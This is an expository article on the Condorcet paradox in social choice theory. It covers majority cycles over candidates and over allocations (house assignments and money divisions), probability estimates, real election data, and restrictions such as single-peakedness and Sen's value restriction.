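# The Condorcet paradox when the alternatives are allocations: why a weak Condorcet winner can fail to exist under simple preferences

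## Majority comparisons, Condorcet winners, and allocations as alternatives

The Condorcet paradox occurs when a group compares three or more alternatives two at a time by majority vote and the majorities form a cycle, so that every alternative loses to some other. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and political philosopher who described it in 1785. The textbook setting is an election in which voters may rank the candidates in any order. But a group can also vote on how to divide things among its members, such as offices among employees or apartments among tenants. The alternatives are then whole allocations, and it is natural to assume that each person cares only about her own item. Whether the paradox can still occur under these much simpler preferences is a question for both social choice theory, which studies how individual preferences can yield a collective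 decision, and matching theory, which studies how to pair people with items or with each other.

### Majority votes between two alternatives

The model has a finite set of alternatives and a group of agents, such as the voters in an election. Each agent has a preference ranking, which orders the alternatives from best to worst and may contain ties. An agent is indifferent between tied alternatives, and a ranking without ties is strict. A profile lists every agent's ranking.

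In a pairwise majority vote between alternatives x and y, each agent casts one vote for the alternative she prefers, no matter how strongly she prefers it, and abstains if she is indifferent. Let N(x, y) be the number of agents who prefer x to y. Alternative x beats y if N(x, y) is larger than N(y, x), and the two tie if the numbers are equal.

Agents who are indifferent between two allocations count as abstaining. In a group of a hundred, if three agents prefer x, two prefer y and the other ninety-five are indifferent, x beats y. Indifference never arises in elections with strict rankings, but it is common in votes on allocations, because two allocations may differ only in what two people receive. Informal definitions often use the phrase "a majority of the agents" loosely, but the formal ones compare the number who prefer x with the number who prefer y, as in *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto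 Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (Kavitha, Matuschke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026).

Suppose a town council of five must choose between a library, a park and a pool. Two members rank the park first, the library second and the pool last. Two others have the reverse order. The fifth ranks the library first, then the park, then the pool. The library beats the park by three votes to two, because the two members who rank the pool first also prefer the library to the park. It also beats the pool by three to two, because the two who rank the park first prefer the library to the pool. So the library beats both alternatives, although only one member ranks it first.

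A strict Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other, as the library does. A weak Condorcet winner is an alternative that no other beats, though it may tie with some or all of them. In symbols, x is a strict Condorcet winner if N(x, y) > N(y, x) for every other alternative y, and a weak one if N(x, y) ≥ N(y, x) for every other y.

Even with only two voters, an alternative can be a weak Condorcet winner without being a strict one. Suppose Ann prefers x to y, Bob prefers y to x, and there are no other alternatives. Then x and y tie, so both are weak Condorcet winners and neither is a strict one. A profile can have several weak Condorcet winners but at most one strict one, since two strict winners would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

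The difference disappears when the number of agents is odd and nobody is indifferent between any two alternatives. Everyone then votes in every comparison, and an odd number of votes cannot split evenly, so an alternative that never loses a comparison wins all of them. Both conditions matter. If a third agent joins Ann and Bob but is indifferent, the number of agents is odd and the vote is still tied.

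A majority cycle is a sequence of alternatives in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. If there are finitely many alternatives and none is a weak Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every alternative is then beaten by another, so if we move repeatedly from an alternative to one that beats it, we eventually return to one we have already visited. A profile with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner, because the cycle may run among lower-placed alternatives while some other alternative beats all of them. For a group that has to choose an alternative, whether a weak Condorcet winner exists usually matters more than whether there is a cycle.

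### Which profiles can occur

A domain is the set of profiles that the rules or the subject matter allow. It is unrestricted if agents may hold any ranking of the alternatives, and restricted otherwise. Three candidates can be strictly ranked in six ways, so three voters can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and more if voters can be indifferent between candidates.

The size of a preference domain is a poor guide to whether majority cycles can arise in it. If all agents must share one strict ranking of the alternatives, majority voting produces that same ranking, so there is no cycle. Removing a single profile that has no cycle, by contrast, leaves every profile with a cycle in place. A smaller domain may therefore still contain profiles with cycles, and these may even make up a larger share of it than of the unrestricted domain.

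A guarantee that holds for every profile in a domain also holds in any smaller domain within it. An example of a cycle may not carry over, because the restriction may exclude the profile that produces it. So the famous cycle with three voters and three candidates proves that the paradox occurs in the unrestricted domain, but it does not show that the paradox occurs in a restricted domain that excludes that profile.

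### Assignments of houses as the alternatives

Matching theorists usually call indivisible items of any kind "houses". The basic model has n agents and n houses, and each agent strictly ranks all the houses. An assignment gives every agent exactly one house. With three agents and houses a, b and c, (b, a, c) means that agent 1 gets b, agent 2 gets a and agent 3 gets c. The first agent can receive any of the n houses, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, so there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 assignments. That makes 6 assignments for three agents, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten.

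Agents rank houses, but a vote on assignments requires rankings of assignments. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (Brandt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives these from the house rankings. The alternatives are all possible assignments. An agent prefers one assignment to another if it gives her a house she ranks higher, and she is indifferent if both give her the same house. For example, if agent 1 ranks a above b above c, she ranks (a, b, c) and (a, c, b) equal first, (b, a, c) and (b, c, a) equal second, and (c, a, b) and (c, b, a) equal last.

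House allocation is therefore voting on a restricted domain. The alternatives are the n! assignments, and the only possible profiles are those generated in this way from agents' rankings of houses. The model excludes agents who care about which houses others receive, such as someone who wants to live next door to a friend or who cares more about her rival's house than her own.

The matching literature calls a weak Condorcet winner among assignments a popular assignment. The related term "popular matching" covers markets in which some agents may receive nothing. *Popular Matchings* (Abraham, Irving and colleagues, 2007) matches applicants to posts and lets each applicant list only the posts she would accept. She prefers any of these posts to none, and the comparison is otherwise the same as before.

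*Majority Graphs of Assignment Problems and Properties of Popular Random Assignments* (Brandt, Hofbauer and Suderland, 2017) illustrates majority comparisons with a market of three agents and three objects. Agents 1 and 3 rank a above b above c, and agent 2 ranks b above a above c. The table compares the assignment (a, b, c) with each of the other five.

| Rival assignment | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Votes for (a, b, c) : votes for rival |
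|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c, b) | abstains | for (a, b, c) | for rival | 1 : 1 |
| (b, a, c) | for (a, b, c) | for (a, b, c) | abstains | 2 : 0 |
| (b, c, a) | for (a, b, c) | for (a, b, c) | for rival | 2 : 1 |
| (c, a, b) | for (a, b, c) | for (a, b, c) | for rival | 2 : 1 |
| (c, b, a) | for (a, b, c) | abstains | for rival | 1 : 1 |

The assignment (a, b, c) never loses, so it is popular, even though agent 3 gets the house she likes least. It is not a strict Condorcet winner, because two of the votes end in ties despite the odd number of agents. The only other popular assignment in this market is (c, b, a), which disadvantages agent 1 instead.

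An assignment is Pareto-optimal if no other assignment makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In the second row, moving from (b, a, c) to (a, b, c) makes agents 1 and 2 better off and does not affect agent 3, so (b, a, c) is not Pareto-optimal. Every popular assignment is Pareto-optimal, since an alternative that helped someone and hurt nobody would receive all the votes cast.

Brandt, Chen and their co-authors note that a strict Condorcet winner exists among assignments only when all agents have different favourite houses. When they do, the winner simply gives everyone her favourite. If two agents both want house a, the two possible assignments tie at one vote each, as in Ann and Bob's case. The question of existence is therefore nearly always about weak Condorcet winners.

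### Where the idea comes from

Condorcet wrote about elections, and in 1973 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors extended social choice to allocations. *Assignment Problem Based on Ordinal Preferences* uses only preference orders, whereas earlier work on assignment had maximised a total of numerical values. In *Match making*, Gärdenfors (1975) compared assignments by majority in markets where both sides have preferences, and used the term "majority assignments". According to Cseh's (2017) survey chapter *Popular Matchings*, little followed for decades, until Abraham, Irving, Kavitha and Mehlhorn studied the one-sided case in a 2005 conference paper of the same title, published in a journal in 2007.

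The link to voting became explicit gradually. In 2017, Cseh described popular matchings as the weak Condorcet winners of a vote over all matchings, and *Random Assignment with Optional Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2017) called assignment a special case of voting and stated the indifference condition explicitly. It follows, as Brandt, Chen and colleagues noted in February 2026, that a market without a popular assignment is an instance of the Condorcet paradox on a restricted domain, rather than just analogous to it.

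### How little a ranking of houses contains

The restriction is severe. With five agents and five houses, there are 120 possible assignments and 7,140 pairs of assignments. An agent's ranking of the houses settles ten comparisons, one for each pair of houses, and these determine her preferences over all 7,140 pairs of assignments. She is indifferent in the 1,380 pairs where both assignments give her the same house, and she prefers one assignment to the other in the remaining 5,760. Her ranking of the assignments always has five levels, one for each house, with 24 assignments on each.

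For a given agent, only 120 rankings of assignments have this form, one for each order of the five houses. A voter who could put 120 candidates in any strict order would have 120! possible rankings, a number with 199 digits. Five agents who rank houses can produce 120 to the fifth power, or about 25 billion, profiles, whereas the number of possible profiles for five such voters has nearly a thousand digits.

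Guarantees from voting theory also hold in this small domain, unless they assume that voters rank all the alternatives strictly, as many do. Kavitha and colleagues point out that even a strict ranking of houses gives only a ranking with ties over assignments, so theorems that assume strict rankings do not apply to assignments without a new proof.

In an ordinary election, one can find a weak Condorcet winner by running all the pairwise votes. With ten agents and ten houses, however, checking a single assignment this way would take 3,628,799 votes. Abraham and colleagues found a much faster test that uses only the agents' rankings of houses.

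Simple preferences also limit the results that majority voting can produce. In ordinary voting, with enough voters, every pattern of pairwise wins and ties arises from some profile. Brandt, Hofbauer and Suderland observe that rankings of houses can generate only a small part of these patterns. For instance, with three or more agents there is always at least one tie. Of any three agents, at least two agree on which of two given houses is better. If those two hold the houses and swap them, one votes for the swap and the other against, while the remaining agents keep their houses and are indifferent.

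Preferences this simple rule out some patterns, but they still allow cycles. Three agents who rank three houses in the same order are enough to produce one. Two agents who rank the houses identically vote against each other on a proposal to exchange their houses, because both want the better one, whereas two voters who rank candidates identically always vote the same way.

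## Three voters and three candidates: the paradox with no restriction on preferences

The standard example of a majority cycle has three voters, who rank candidates A, B and C as follows.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | A | B | C |
| Middle choice | B | C | A |
| Bottom choice | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by two to one. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by two to one. Every candidate loses to one of the others, so the profile has no weak Condorcet winner.

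Each voter has an ordinary strict ranking, and the cycle comes from how the rankings fit together. Each candidate is first once, second once and third once. If the candidates are arranged in a circle, with A followed by B, B by C, and C by A, then each voter ranks them in that order from a different starting point. A voter ranks a candidate above the next one on the circle unless her list starts with that next one. Each candidate starts exactly one list, so each beats the next one by two votes to one. With ten candidates and ten voters, one for each starting point, each candidate beats the next one by nine votes to one, so the defeats in a cycle can be close to unanimous.

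If the three voters decide in two rounds, with the winner of the first round facing the remaining candidate, the candidate who enters last always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the outcome.

The perfect symmetry makes the example easy to check, but a cycle can occur without it. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010) reproduce Condorcet's own example, which has 60 voters, in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters’ Preferences*. In it, 23 voters rank the candidates ABC (A first, C last), 17 rank them BCA, 10 CAB, 8 CBA and 2 BAC. A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25.

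### Every pattern of majorities is possible

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that for any choice of a winner in each pair of candidates, some profile of strict rankings gives exactly those results under majority voting.

*Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) writes out the proof, which uses two voters for each pair of candidates. Suppose there are five candidates and A should beat B. One voter ranks them ABCDE and the other EDCAB. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair because the second ranking moves C, D and E above A and B and reverses the order of those three. Together, the two voters add two votes for A over B and cancel out on every other pair. Adding two such voters for each pair that should have a winner gives that winner a margin of two votes. A pair that should tie needs no voters, so the theorem also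 covers patterns with ties.

For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the recipe gives six ballots: ABC and CAB for the first win, BCA and ABC for the second, and CAB and BCA for the third. These are the three rankings from the table above, each held by two voters.

*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) has another construction. It starts with one voter for every possible ranking, so that all pairs tie. To make A beat B, it swaps the two on every ballot that ranks B first and A second, which affects no other pair. With three candidates this leads to the same six ballots, but with ten it would take more than three million voters, whereas McGarvey's method takes 90.

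Even 90 voters are more than necessary. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), Stearns showed in 1959 that n + 2 voters are enough to produce every pattern for n candidates, and later work established that the number required grows roughly like n divided by its logarithm. As Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) explain in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, three voters can produce every pattern without ties on up to seven candidates, but not every one on eight. They showed that five voters can produce every such pattern on twelve candidates but not on 22, and the exact limit is still unknown. Despite these limits, the paradox can occur with only three voters.

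The construction works only if voters can rank the alternatives in any strict order, so it does not apply to agents who rank only houses.

### How often there is a winner if rankings are random

McGarvey's theorem shows that majority cycles are possible, but not how often they occur. The usual starting point for estimating their frequency is the impartial culture, a model in which each voter's ranking is drawn independently and all rankings are equally likely. With three voters and three candidates, the 216 possible profiles are then equally likely, so the probability of a cycle is the number of cyclic profiles divided by 216.

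In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each win needs at least two votes, so the cycle needs at least six. No voter can supply more than two, because anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Three voters can therefore produce the cycle only if each of them supplies two votes and each win receives two. The rankings that supply two are ABC, BCA and CAB, and each goes against a different one of the three wins. So each voter must hold a different one of these rankings, which can happen in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The cycle in the opposite direction adds another 6, making 12 cyclic profiles out of 216, or 5.6%. In the other 204, one candidate wins both of her contests, so the probability of a Condorcet winner is 94.4%.

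The same argument shows that four voters with strict rankings of three candidates never produce a cycle. Each win would need three votes, making nine in all, and four voters supply at most eight. *Condorcet Proportions and Kelly's Conjectures* (Fishburn, Gehrlein and Maskin, 1979) finds that with three candidates, a weak Condorcet winner always exists for two or four voters. With six voters, one is missing in only 5 of every 1,296 profiles. Even-sized groups have a weak Condorcet winner more often than odd-sized groups because their contests can tie. Exact ties are rare in large electorates, so this advantage disappears.

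With an odd number of voters, the probability of a winner declines slowly as the number grows, from 94.4% with three voters to 93.1% with five and 91.8% with fifteen, toward a limit of about 91.2%. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published this limit in 1952 without explaining how he found it. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari derive it in full in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*.

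At most one candidate can win both of her contests, and by symmetry all three have the same chance, so the probability of a winner is three times the probability that A beats both B and C. Each voter gets a score of +1 if she prefers A to B and −1 if she prefers B to A, and a second score in the same way for A against C. A beats both rivals if both scores add up to a positive total across the voters. In two of the six rankings A is first and both scores are +1, in two A is last and both are −1, and in the other two A is in the middle and the scores differ. The scores agree in four rankings and differ in two, so their correlation is 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3.

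By the central limit theorem, the two totals, suitably rescaled, approach a two-dimensional normal distribution with this correlation as the number of voters grows. The probability that both are positive approaches 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. Multiplying by three gives

3/4 + (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.912.

This leaves cycles with a probability of about 8.8%, compared with 25% if a fair coin decided each of the three contests. The coins would give eight equally likely results, of which six put the candidates in order and two are cycles. The resulting 3/4 probability of a winner is the first term of the formula. The second term comes entirely from the correlation. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, attributes the difference to every ballot being an ordered list. If A has beaten B, A probably ranks high on many ballots, which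 also helps A against C.

With more candidates, a Condorcet winner has to beat more opponents. The table gives the probability that one exists under the impartial culture, and the last column gives the probability if fair coins decided every contest.

| Candidates | Three voters | Very many voters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 91.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 74.9% | 31.3% |
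| 6 | 79.8% | 68.5% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 58.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 67.6% | 51.1% | 2.0% |

Fishburn and his co-authors proved that, with three voters, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls with every added candidate. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari proved the same for the limit of this probability as the number of voters grows. That limit approaches zero as more candidates are added.

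*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) shows how fast this probability falls when a small group faces a very long list of options, such as friends choosing among holiday rentals. The question had been open for about fifty years, except in the case of three voters. For 2k − 1 voters and n alternatives, with k fixed and n large, the probability is close to a constant times n to the power −(k − 1)/k. For three voters, k = 2 and the probability is about 2.78/√n, which is 2.8% with ten thousand alternatives. With five voters the power is −2/3, and it approaches −1 as the group grows.

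A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an alternative is about a fraction x of the way down each of the three voters' lists. A random rival beats it if at least two voters place the rival higher, which happens with probability about 3x² when x is small. There are about n rivals, so the alternative has a fair chance of being unbeaten only if x is no larger than about 1/√n. The probability that a given alternative is that high on three independent lists is about (1/√n)³. Since there are n alternatives, the probability that at least one of them is that high on all three lists is about n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n.

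Sauermann's result is for a fixed number of voters. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, showed that the probability of a Condorcet winner also tends to zero when the numbers of voters and candidates both grow, provided that the number of voters grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of candidates.

### Whether the impartial culture is the worst case

Real voters do not rank candidates at random, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they would still be useful if we knew whether they were too high or too low. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) argued in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that the percentages are too high, and proved that, under certain conditions, no other distribution of rankings makes cycles more likely.

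The first half of the proof treats the voters as a random sample from a much larger population. If more people in the population prefer A to B than B to A, even by a small margin, a large enough sample will almost certainly show the same majority. So if the population has no cycle, a large sample can have one only if all three pairs are exactly tied in the population. The second half shows that, among populations in which all three pairs are tied, cycles are most frequent when the six strict rankings are equally common. Ties alone do not make cycles possible. If half the people rank the candidates ABC and half CBA, every pair is tied, but any sample with an odd number of voters has a majority for one of the two rankings and therefore no cycle.

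Jones and others simulated elections in which voters could rank candidates equal. With three candidates and 1,000,001 voters, allowing equal rankings lowered the frequency of cycles from 8.8% to 5.6%, which they took to be closer to reality. Tsetlin and colleagues replied that almost any departure from the impartial culture, realistic or not, lowers the frequency, so the drop is little evidence about actual voters.

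The proof covers only three candidates, and the extension to more is a conjecture. It also concerns the limit of very large electorates. Suppose that slightly more than half of a population ranks the candidates ABC and the rest are split evenly between BCA and CAB. About three quarters then prefer A to B, about three quarters prefer B to C, and just over half prefer A to C. A sample of a thousand voters will almost certainly have the first two majorities, but if A's lead over C in the population is tiny, C will beat A nearly half the time, creating a cycle. A would reliably beat C only in a much larger sample.

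The population itself must also be free of cycles. Sauermann showed that, without this condition, the probability of a Condorcet winner is lowest when voters draw with equal probability from only the rankings formed by going around a circle of candidates in one direction from each starting point. With three voters and three candidates, a winner then exists with probability 7/9, or 77.8%, compared with 94.4% under the impartial culture. The probability tends to zero as the number of voters grows. Sauermann presented this as a refutation of Gehrlein's earlier claim that the impartial culture gives a general lower bound. It does not contradict the theorem of Tsetlin and his co-authors, because the population in Sauermann's result has a cycle.

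### Counts from real elections

Checking whether an election had a Condorcet winner requires the full ranked ballots, which have become much easier to obtain. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined 1,936 elections from three countries.

| Elections | Number | Average number of candidates | Average number of voters | No strict Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
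| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |

In total, 16 elections (0.8%) had no strict Condorcet winner. Under the impartial culture, 25% to 37% of large elections with five to seven candidates would lack one.

The two American exceptions were very close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. In a 2022 race for the Oakland school board, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. We would expect narrow margins if cycles in large electorates usually come from near ties. The Minneapolis cycle may be an artefact of the ballot, which did not let voters rank all five candidates. *Ranked Choice Bedlam* makes this point and describes the Oakland race as the first documented election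 without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate.

 *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) also notes how rarely ranked-choice elections lack a Condorcet winner.

Most national elections don't use ranked ballots, but surveys offer a substitute. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) derived rankings from surveys of 253 elections in 59 countries, in which respondents had rated the parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared once they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Ratings are less direct evidence than ballots, but this result also suggests that cycles are rare.

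Results outside politics are more mixed. Todd and Volić also found no strict Condorcet winner in 26% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. These polls typically have a few dozen ballots and about nine options. Some of that 26% probably had a tie at the top rather than a cycle, so the share without a weak Condorcet winner is probably lower. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers elections built from many kinds of rankings, including the results of Formula 1 races. A strict Condorcet winner existed in 86% of these elections, but in only 37% of those built from rankings of cities. The finding that cycles are nearly absent therefore applies to political elections with many voters, and may not hold for every group that ranks things.

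### What the simple models are good for

Gehrlein and Lepelley defend using the impartial culture despite this gap between model and data. They say that nobody ever offered it as a description of real elections, and they value it because it exaggerates how often cycles occur. Even so, it produces them in only 9% of three-candidate elections, so cycles should be rare in practice, and they are. The two also note that complete data on voters' preferences are often unavailable, and that a formula lets researchers vary one factor while holding the others fixed.

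One of their examples compares two models. In the impartial culture, each voter in effect draws a ball from an urn with six colours, one for each ranking, and puts it back. In the impartial anonymous culture, each voter also adds another ball of the same colour, so later voters become more likely to agree with earlier ones. This is equivalent to treating every possible tally of the six rankings as equally likely. In a large electorate, the probability of a cycle is about 9% in the first model and 1/16, or about 6%, in the second. Neither model favours any candidate, so the difference comes from the voters' mild tendency to agree.

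The defence works well for three candidates, the case on which Gehrlein and Lepelley concentrate. It is much weaker for ten, where 49% of large elections have no Condorcet winner under the impartial culture. An upper bound that high rules out very little, and it has not been proven to be a bound for more than three candidates. The model therefore cannot explain why Scottish council elections, with seven candidates on average, nearly always have a Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that a few political conflicts, perhaps only the one between left and right, shape most voters' rankings, which would make the rankings needed to complete a cycle too uncommon to matter.

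## A policy on a line and a sum of money: one restriction that prevents cycles and one that does not

If voters disagree only about how far left or right a policy should be, majority cycles can be impossible. The Scottish economist Duncan Black explained why in 1948. His theorem covers alternatives that lie along a line, such as tax rates, budgets or closing times, and it requires one assumption about how voters rank them.

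### Five voters and a tax rate

Suppose five voters must choose an income tax rate, and their ideal rates are 15%, 20%, 28%, 35% and 50%. Each voter likes rates less as they move away from her ideal in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked because a graph of how much she likes each rate rises to one peak and then falls. She prefers the closer of two rates on the same side of her ideal. If they are on opposite sides, she may prefer either, as Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. The voter whose ideal is 35% might prefer 28% to 40%, or the reverse.

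The median ideal rate, 28%, beats every other rate. The table identifies the voters by their ideal rates and compares 28% with five rivals.

| Rival rate | Sure to vote for 28% | Sure to vote for the rival | Could vote either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28, 35, 50 | 15 | 20 |
| 20% | 28, 35, 50 | 15, 20 | none |
| 30% | 15, 20, 28 | 35, 50 | none |
| 40% | 15, 20, 28 | 50 | 35 |
| 60% | 15, 20, 28 | none | 35, 50 |

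The proof is similar for any odd number of voters. Let m be the median ideal and y any higher rate. More than half the voters have an ideal at or below m. For each of them, m either is her ideal or lies between her ideal and y, so she prefers m to y. If y is lower than m, the same argument applies to the voters whose ideals are at or above m. The median ideal is therefore a strict Condorcet winner.

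Only the order of the ideals matters. If the voter at 50% changed her ideal to 90%, the average ideal would rise from 29.6% to 37.6%, but 28% would still win.

With an even number of voters, there are two middle ideals. If a sixth voter with an ideal of 32% joins the group, every rate from 28% to 32% receives at least three of the six votes against any rival. All these rates are weak Condorcet winners, but none is strict.

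Placing the alternatives on a line does not by itself prevent cycles. Suppose three parents vote on a low, medium or high school budget. The first prefers lower budgets to higher ones. The second likes the medium budget best and the low one least. The third would send her child to the public school only if the budget were high. Otherwise she would pay for a private school and want the lowest possible taxes, so she ranks high first, low second and medium last. Low then beats medium, medium beats high and high beats low, each by two votes to one, which is the same cycle as in the example with three candidates. The third parent's preferences have two peaks, one at each end of the line.

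### Sen's value restriction

Among any three tax rates, no voter with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, and this is enough to prevent cycles. In *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, Amartya Sen (1966) generalized several earlier conditions, including single-peakedness, into what economists now call value restriction.

A profile satisfies value restriction if every set of three alternatives includes one that no concerned voter ranks best, or one that none ranks in the middle, or one that none ranks worst. A concerned voter is anyone who is not indifferent among all three. Both the alternative and the position it never takes may differ from one set of three to the next.

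Among any three tax rates, for example, no voter ranks the middle one worst. If a town must put a waste dump somewhere along a road and everyone wants it as far from home as possible, no one ranks the middle one of any three sites best. If two of three candidates belong to the same party, and every voter ranks the third candidate either above both or below both, no one ranks that candidate in the middle.

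The three-voter cycle violates the condition because each candidate is best for one voter, middle for another and worst for the third. Every other cycle among three alternatives must contain the same three rankings. Suppose that nobody is indifferent between alternatives, that A beats B and that B beats C. More than half the voters prefer A to B and more than half prefer B to C, so at least one voter is in both groups and ranks them ABC. If C beat or tied A, the same reasoning would produce a voter who ranks them BCA and another who ranks them CAB. Each alternative would then be best, middle and worst for someone. Value restriction rules this out, so A must beat C.

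Longer cycles are impossible too. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then A beats C and therefore D, so D cannot beat A. If there are finitely many alternatives and no cycles, a weak Condorcet winner must exist.

*A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) proves the theorem by counting how many voters hold each of the six possible rankings of three alternatives. The proof assumes an odd number of voters, which rules out ties. Sen's original theorem also allows indifference if the number of concerned voters is odd for every three alternatives.

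A profile can violate value restriction and still have no cycle. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, one ranks them BCA and one CAB, the profile contains all three rankings needed for a cycle, but A wins because three of the five voters rank it first. Elsholtz and List nevertheless think value restriction is hard to improve on among conditions that depend only on which rankings occur, not on how many voters hold them. If voters can choose freely from a list of strict rankings that violates value restriction, three voters can produce a cycle by each choosing a different ranking from the list.

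### Dividing 100 units of money

Suppose three people divide 100 units of money by majority vote, and each cares only about her own share. These preferences are very simple, yet every division loses to some other division.

If some of the money is left over, sharing it out makes everyone better off. If nothing is left over, taking a little from someone with a positive share and splitting it between the other two makes both of them better off, so the new division wins by two votes to one. For example, (34, 33, 33) loses to (32, 34, 34). Every division, including the equal one, therefore loses to another, so there is no weak Condorcet winner. This is still true if only whole units are allowed, because someone always has at least two units to lose.

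Three divisions that each use up the whole sum can form a cycle.

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Persons 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, persons 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and persons 1 and 2 prefer X to Z. Each division is best for one person, middle for another and worst for the third, so the profile violates value restriction.

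Benjamin Ward studied this problem in *Majority Rule and Allocation* (1961). According to Wittman's *Voting on Income Redistribution* (2005), Ward showed that majority rule is intransitive when selfish voters decide on the distribution of income, so a majority may prefer Y to X and a majority may prefer Z to Y without a majority preferring Z to X. Sen also used the example in a Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), to show that majority rule is especially prone to inconsistency when people vote on how to share something.

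"More for me" determines how each person ranks every division, so this domain contains only one profile, and that profile has no weak Condorcet winner. The single-peaked domain contains a vast number of profiles, all with a weak Condorcet winner. A restriction prevents cycles only if it limits voters' rankings of the alternatives on the ballot in the right way. Single-peakedness limits those rankings directly. Selfishness limits what each person cares about, but three selfish people can still rank three divisions in the pattern that produces a cycle. The same can happen when three people rank three houses in the same order.

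The same selfish people can reach a stable decision if they vote on fewer alternatives. Suppose their incomes are 10, 20 and 70, and they vote only on a flat tax rate, with the revenue shared equally. The first two earn less than the average of 33.3, so they gain from every increase in the rate, while the third loses. Their preferences over tax rates are single-peaked, with ideals of 100%, 100% and 0%. A rate of 100% wins and gives everyone 33.3. But if the group may vote on any division, (50, 50, 0) beats the equal one. *Redistribution with Needs* (2024) proves that several families of redistribution rules each have a majority winner when people may vote only on rules within that family.

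Concern for others can also restore a winner. In Wittman's model, voters care about their own income but also dislike inequality, measured by the average distance of incomes from the mean. Moving from equal shares to (50, 50, 0) gives two voters 16.7 more units each but raises this average distance from 0 to 22.2. Those two voters reject the change if they would give up more than three quarters of a unit of their own income to reduce the average distance by one unit. For an odd number N of voters, the equal division beats all others if voters would give up more than N/(N + 1) of a unit for that reduction. Cycles return if a majority of voters are purely selfish.

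Requiring a larger majority does not prevent cycles when a group divides money. With a hundred people, a proposal to take a little from one person and share it among the rest wins by 99 votes to one. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, generalise this argument to any problem in which a group can take some benefit from one member and use it to make all the others better off. Only a rule that gives someone a veto can prevent such changes.

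They also show how much a person who controls the proposals can gain from this instability. Suppose a chair and three voters start with 25 units each. The chair makes three proposals in turn, and only the three voters vote.

| Stage | Chair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | |
| First proposal | 48 | 26 | 26 | 0 | Voters 1 and 2 |
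| Second proposal | 72 | 27 | 0 | 1 | Voters 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 97 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Voters 2 and 3 |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, although all three voters end up far worse off than at the start. These voters are short-sighted, but Ali and colleagues prove that three rounds are enough for the chair to obtain the whole sum even if voters anticipate every later proposal, as long as they break ties consistently.

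### Why a second dimension makes a difference

If two people divide a fixed sum, one person's share determines the other's, so the possible divisions lie on a line. One person wants to move up the line and the other down, so any two divisions that use the whole sum tie, and every such division is a weak Condorcet winner. With three people, two shares can vary independently, and the possible divisions fill a triangle.

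On a line, a policy can move in only two directions, and at the median neither has majority support. In a plane, a policy can move in infinitely many directions, and it is unbeaten only if none of them has majority support.

The economist Charles Plott worked out in 1967 how much symmetry this requires. If an odd number of voters all have different ideal points and each prefers whichever policy is closer to their own, a policy is unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters form pairs whose ideal points lie in exactly opposite directions from it. On a line, the voters below the median can always pair up with those above it, but in a plane such a pattern would be a coincidence. If several voters share the central ideal point, a weaker symmetry is enough.

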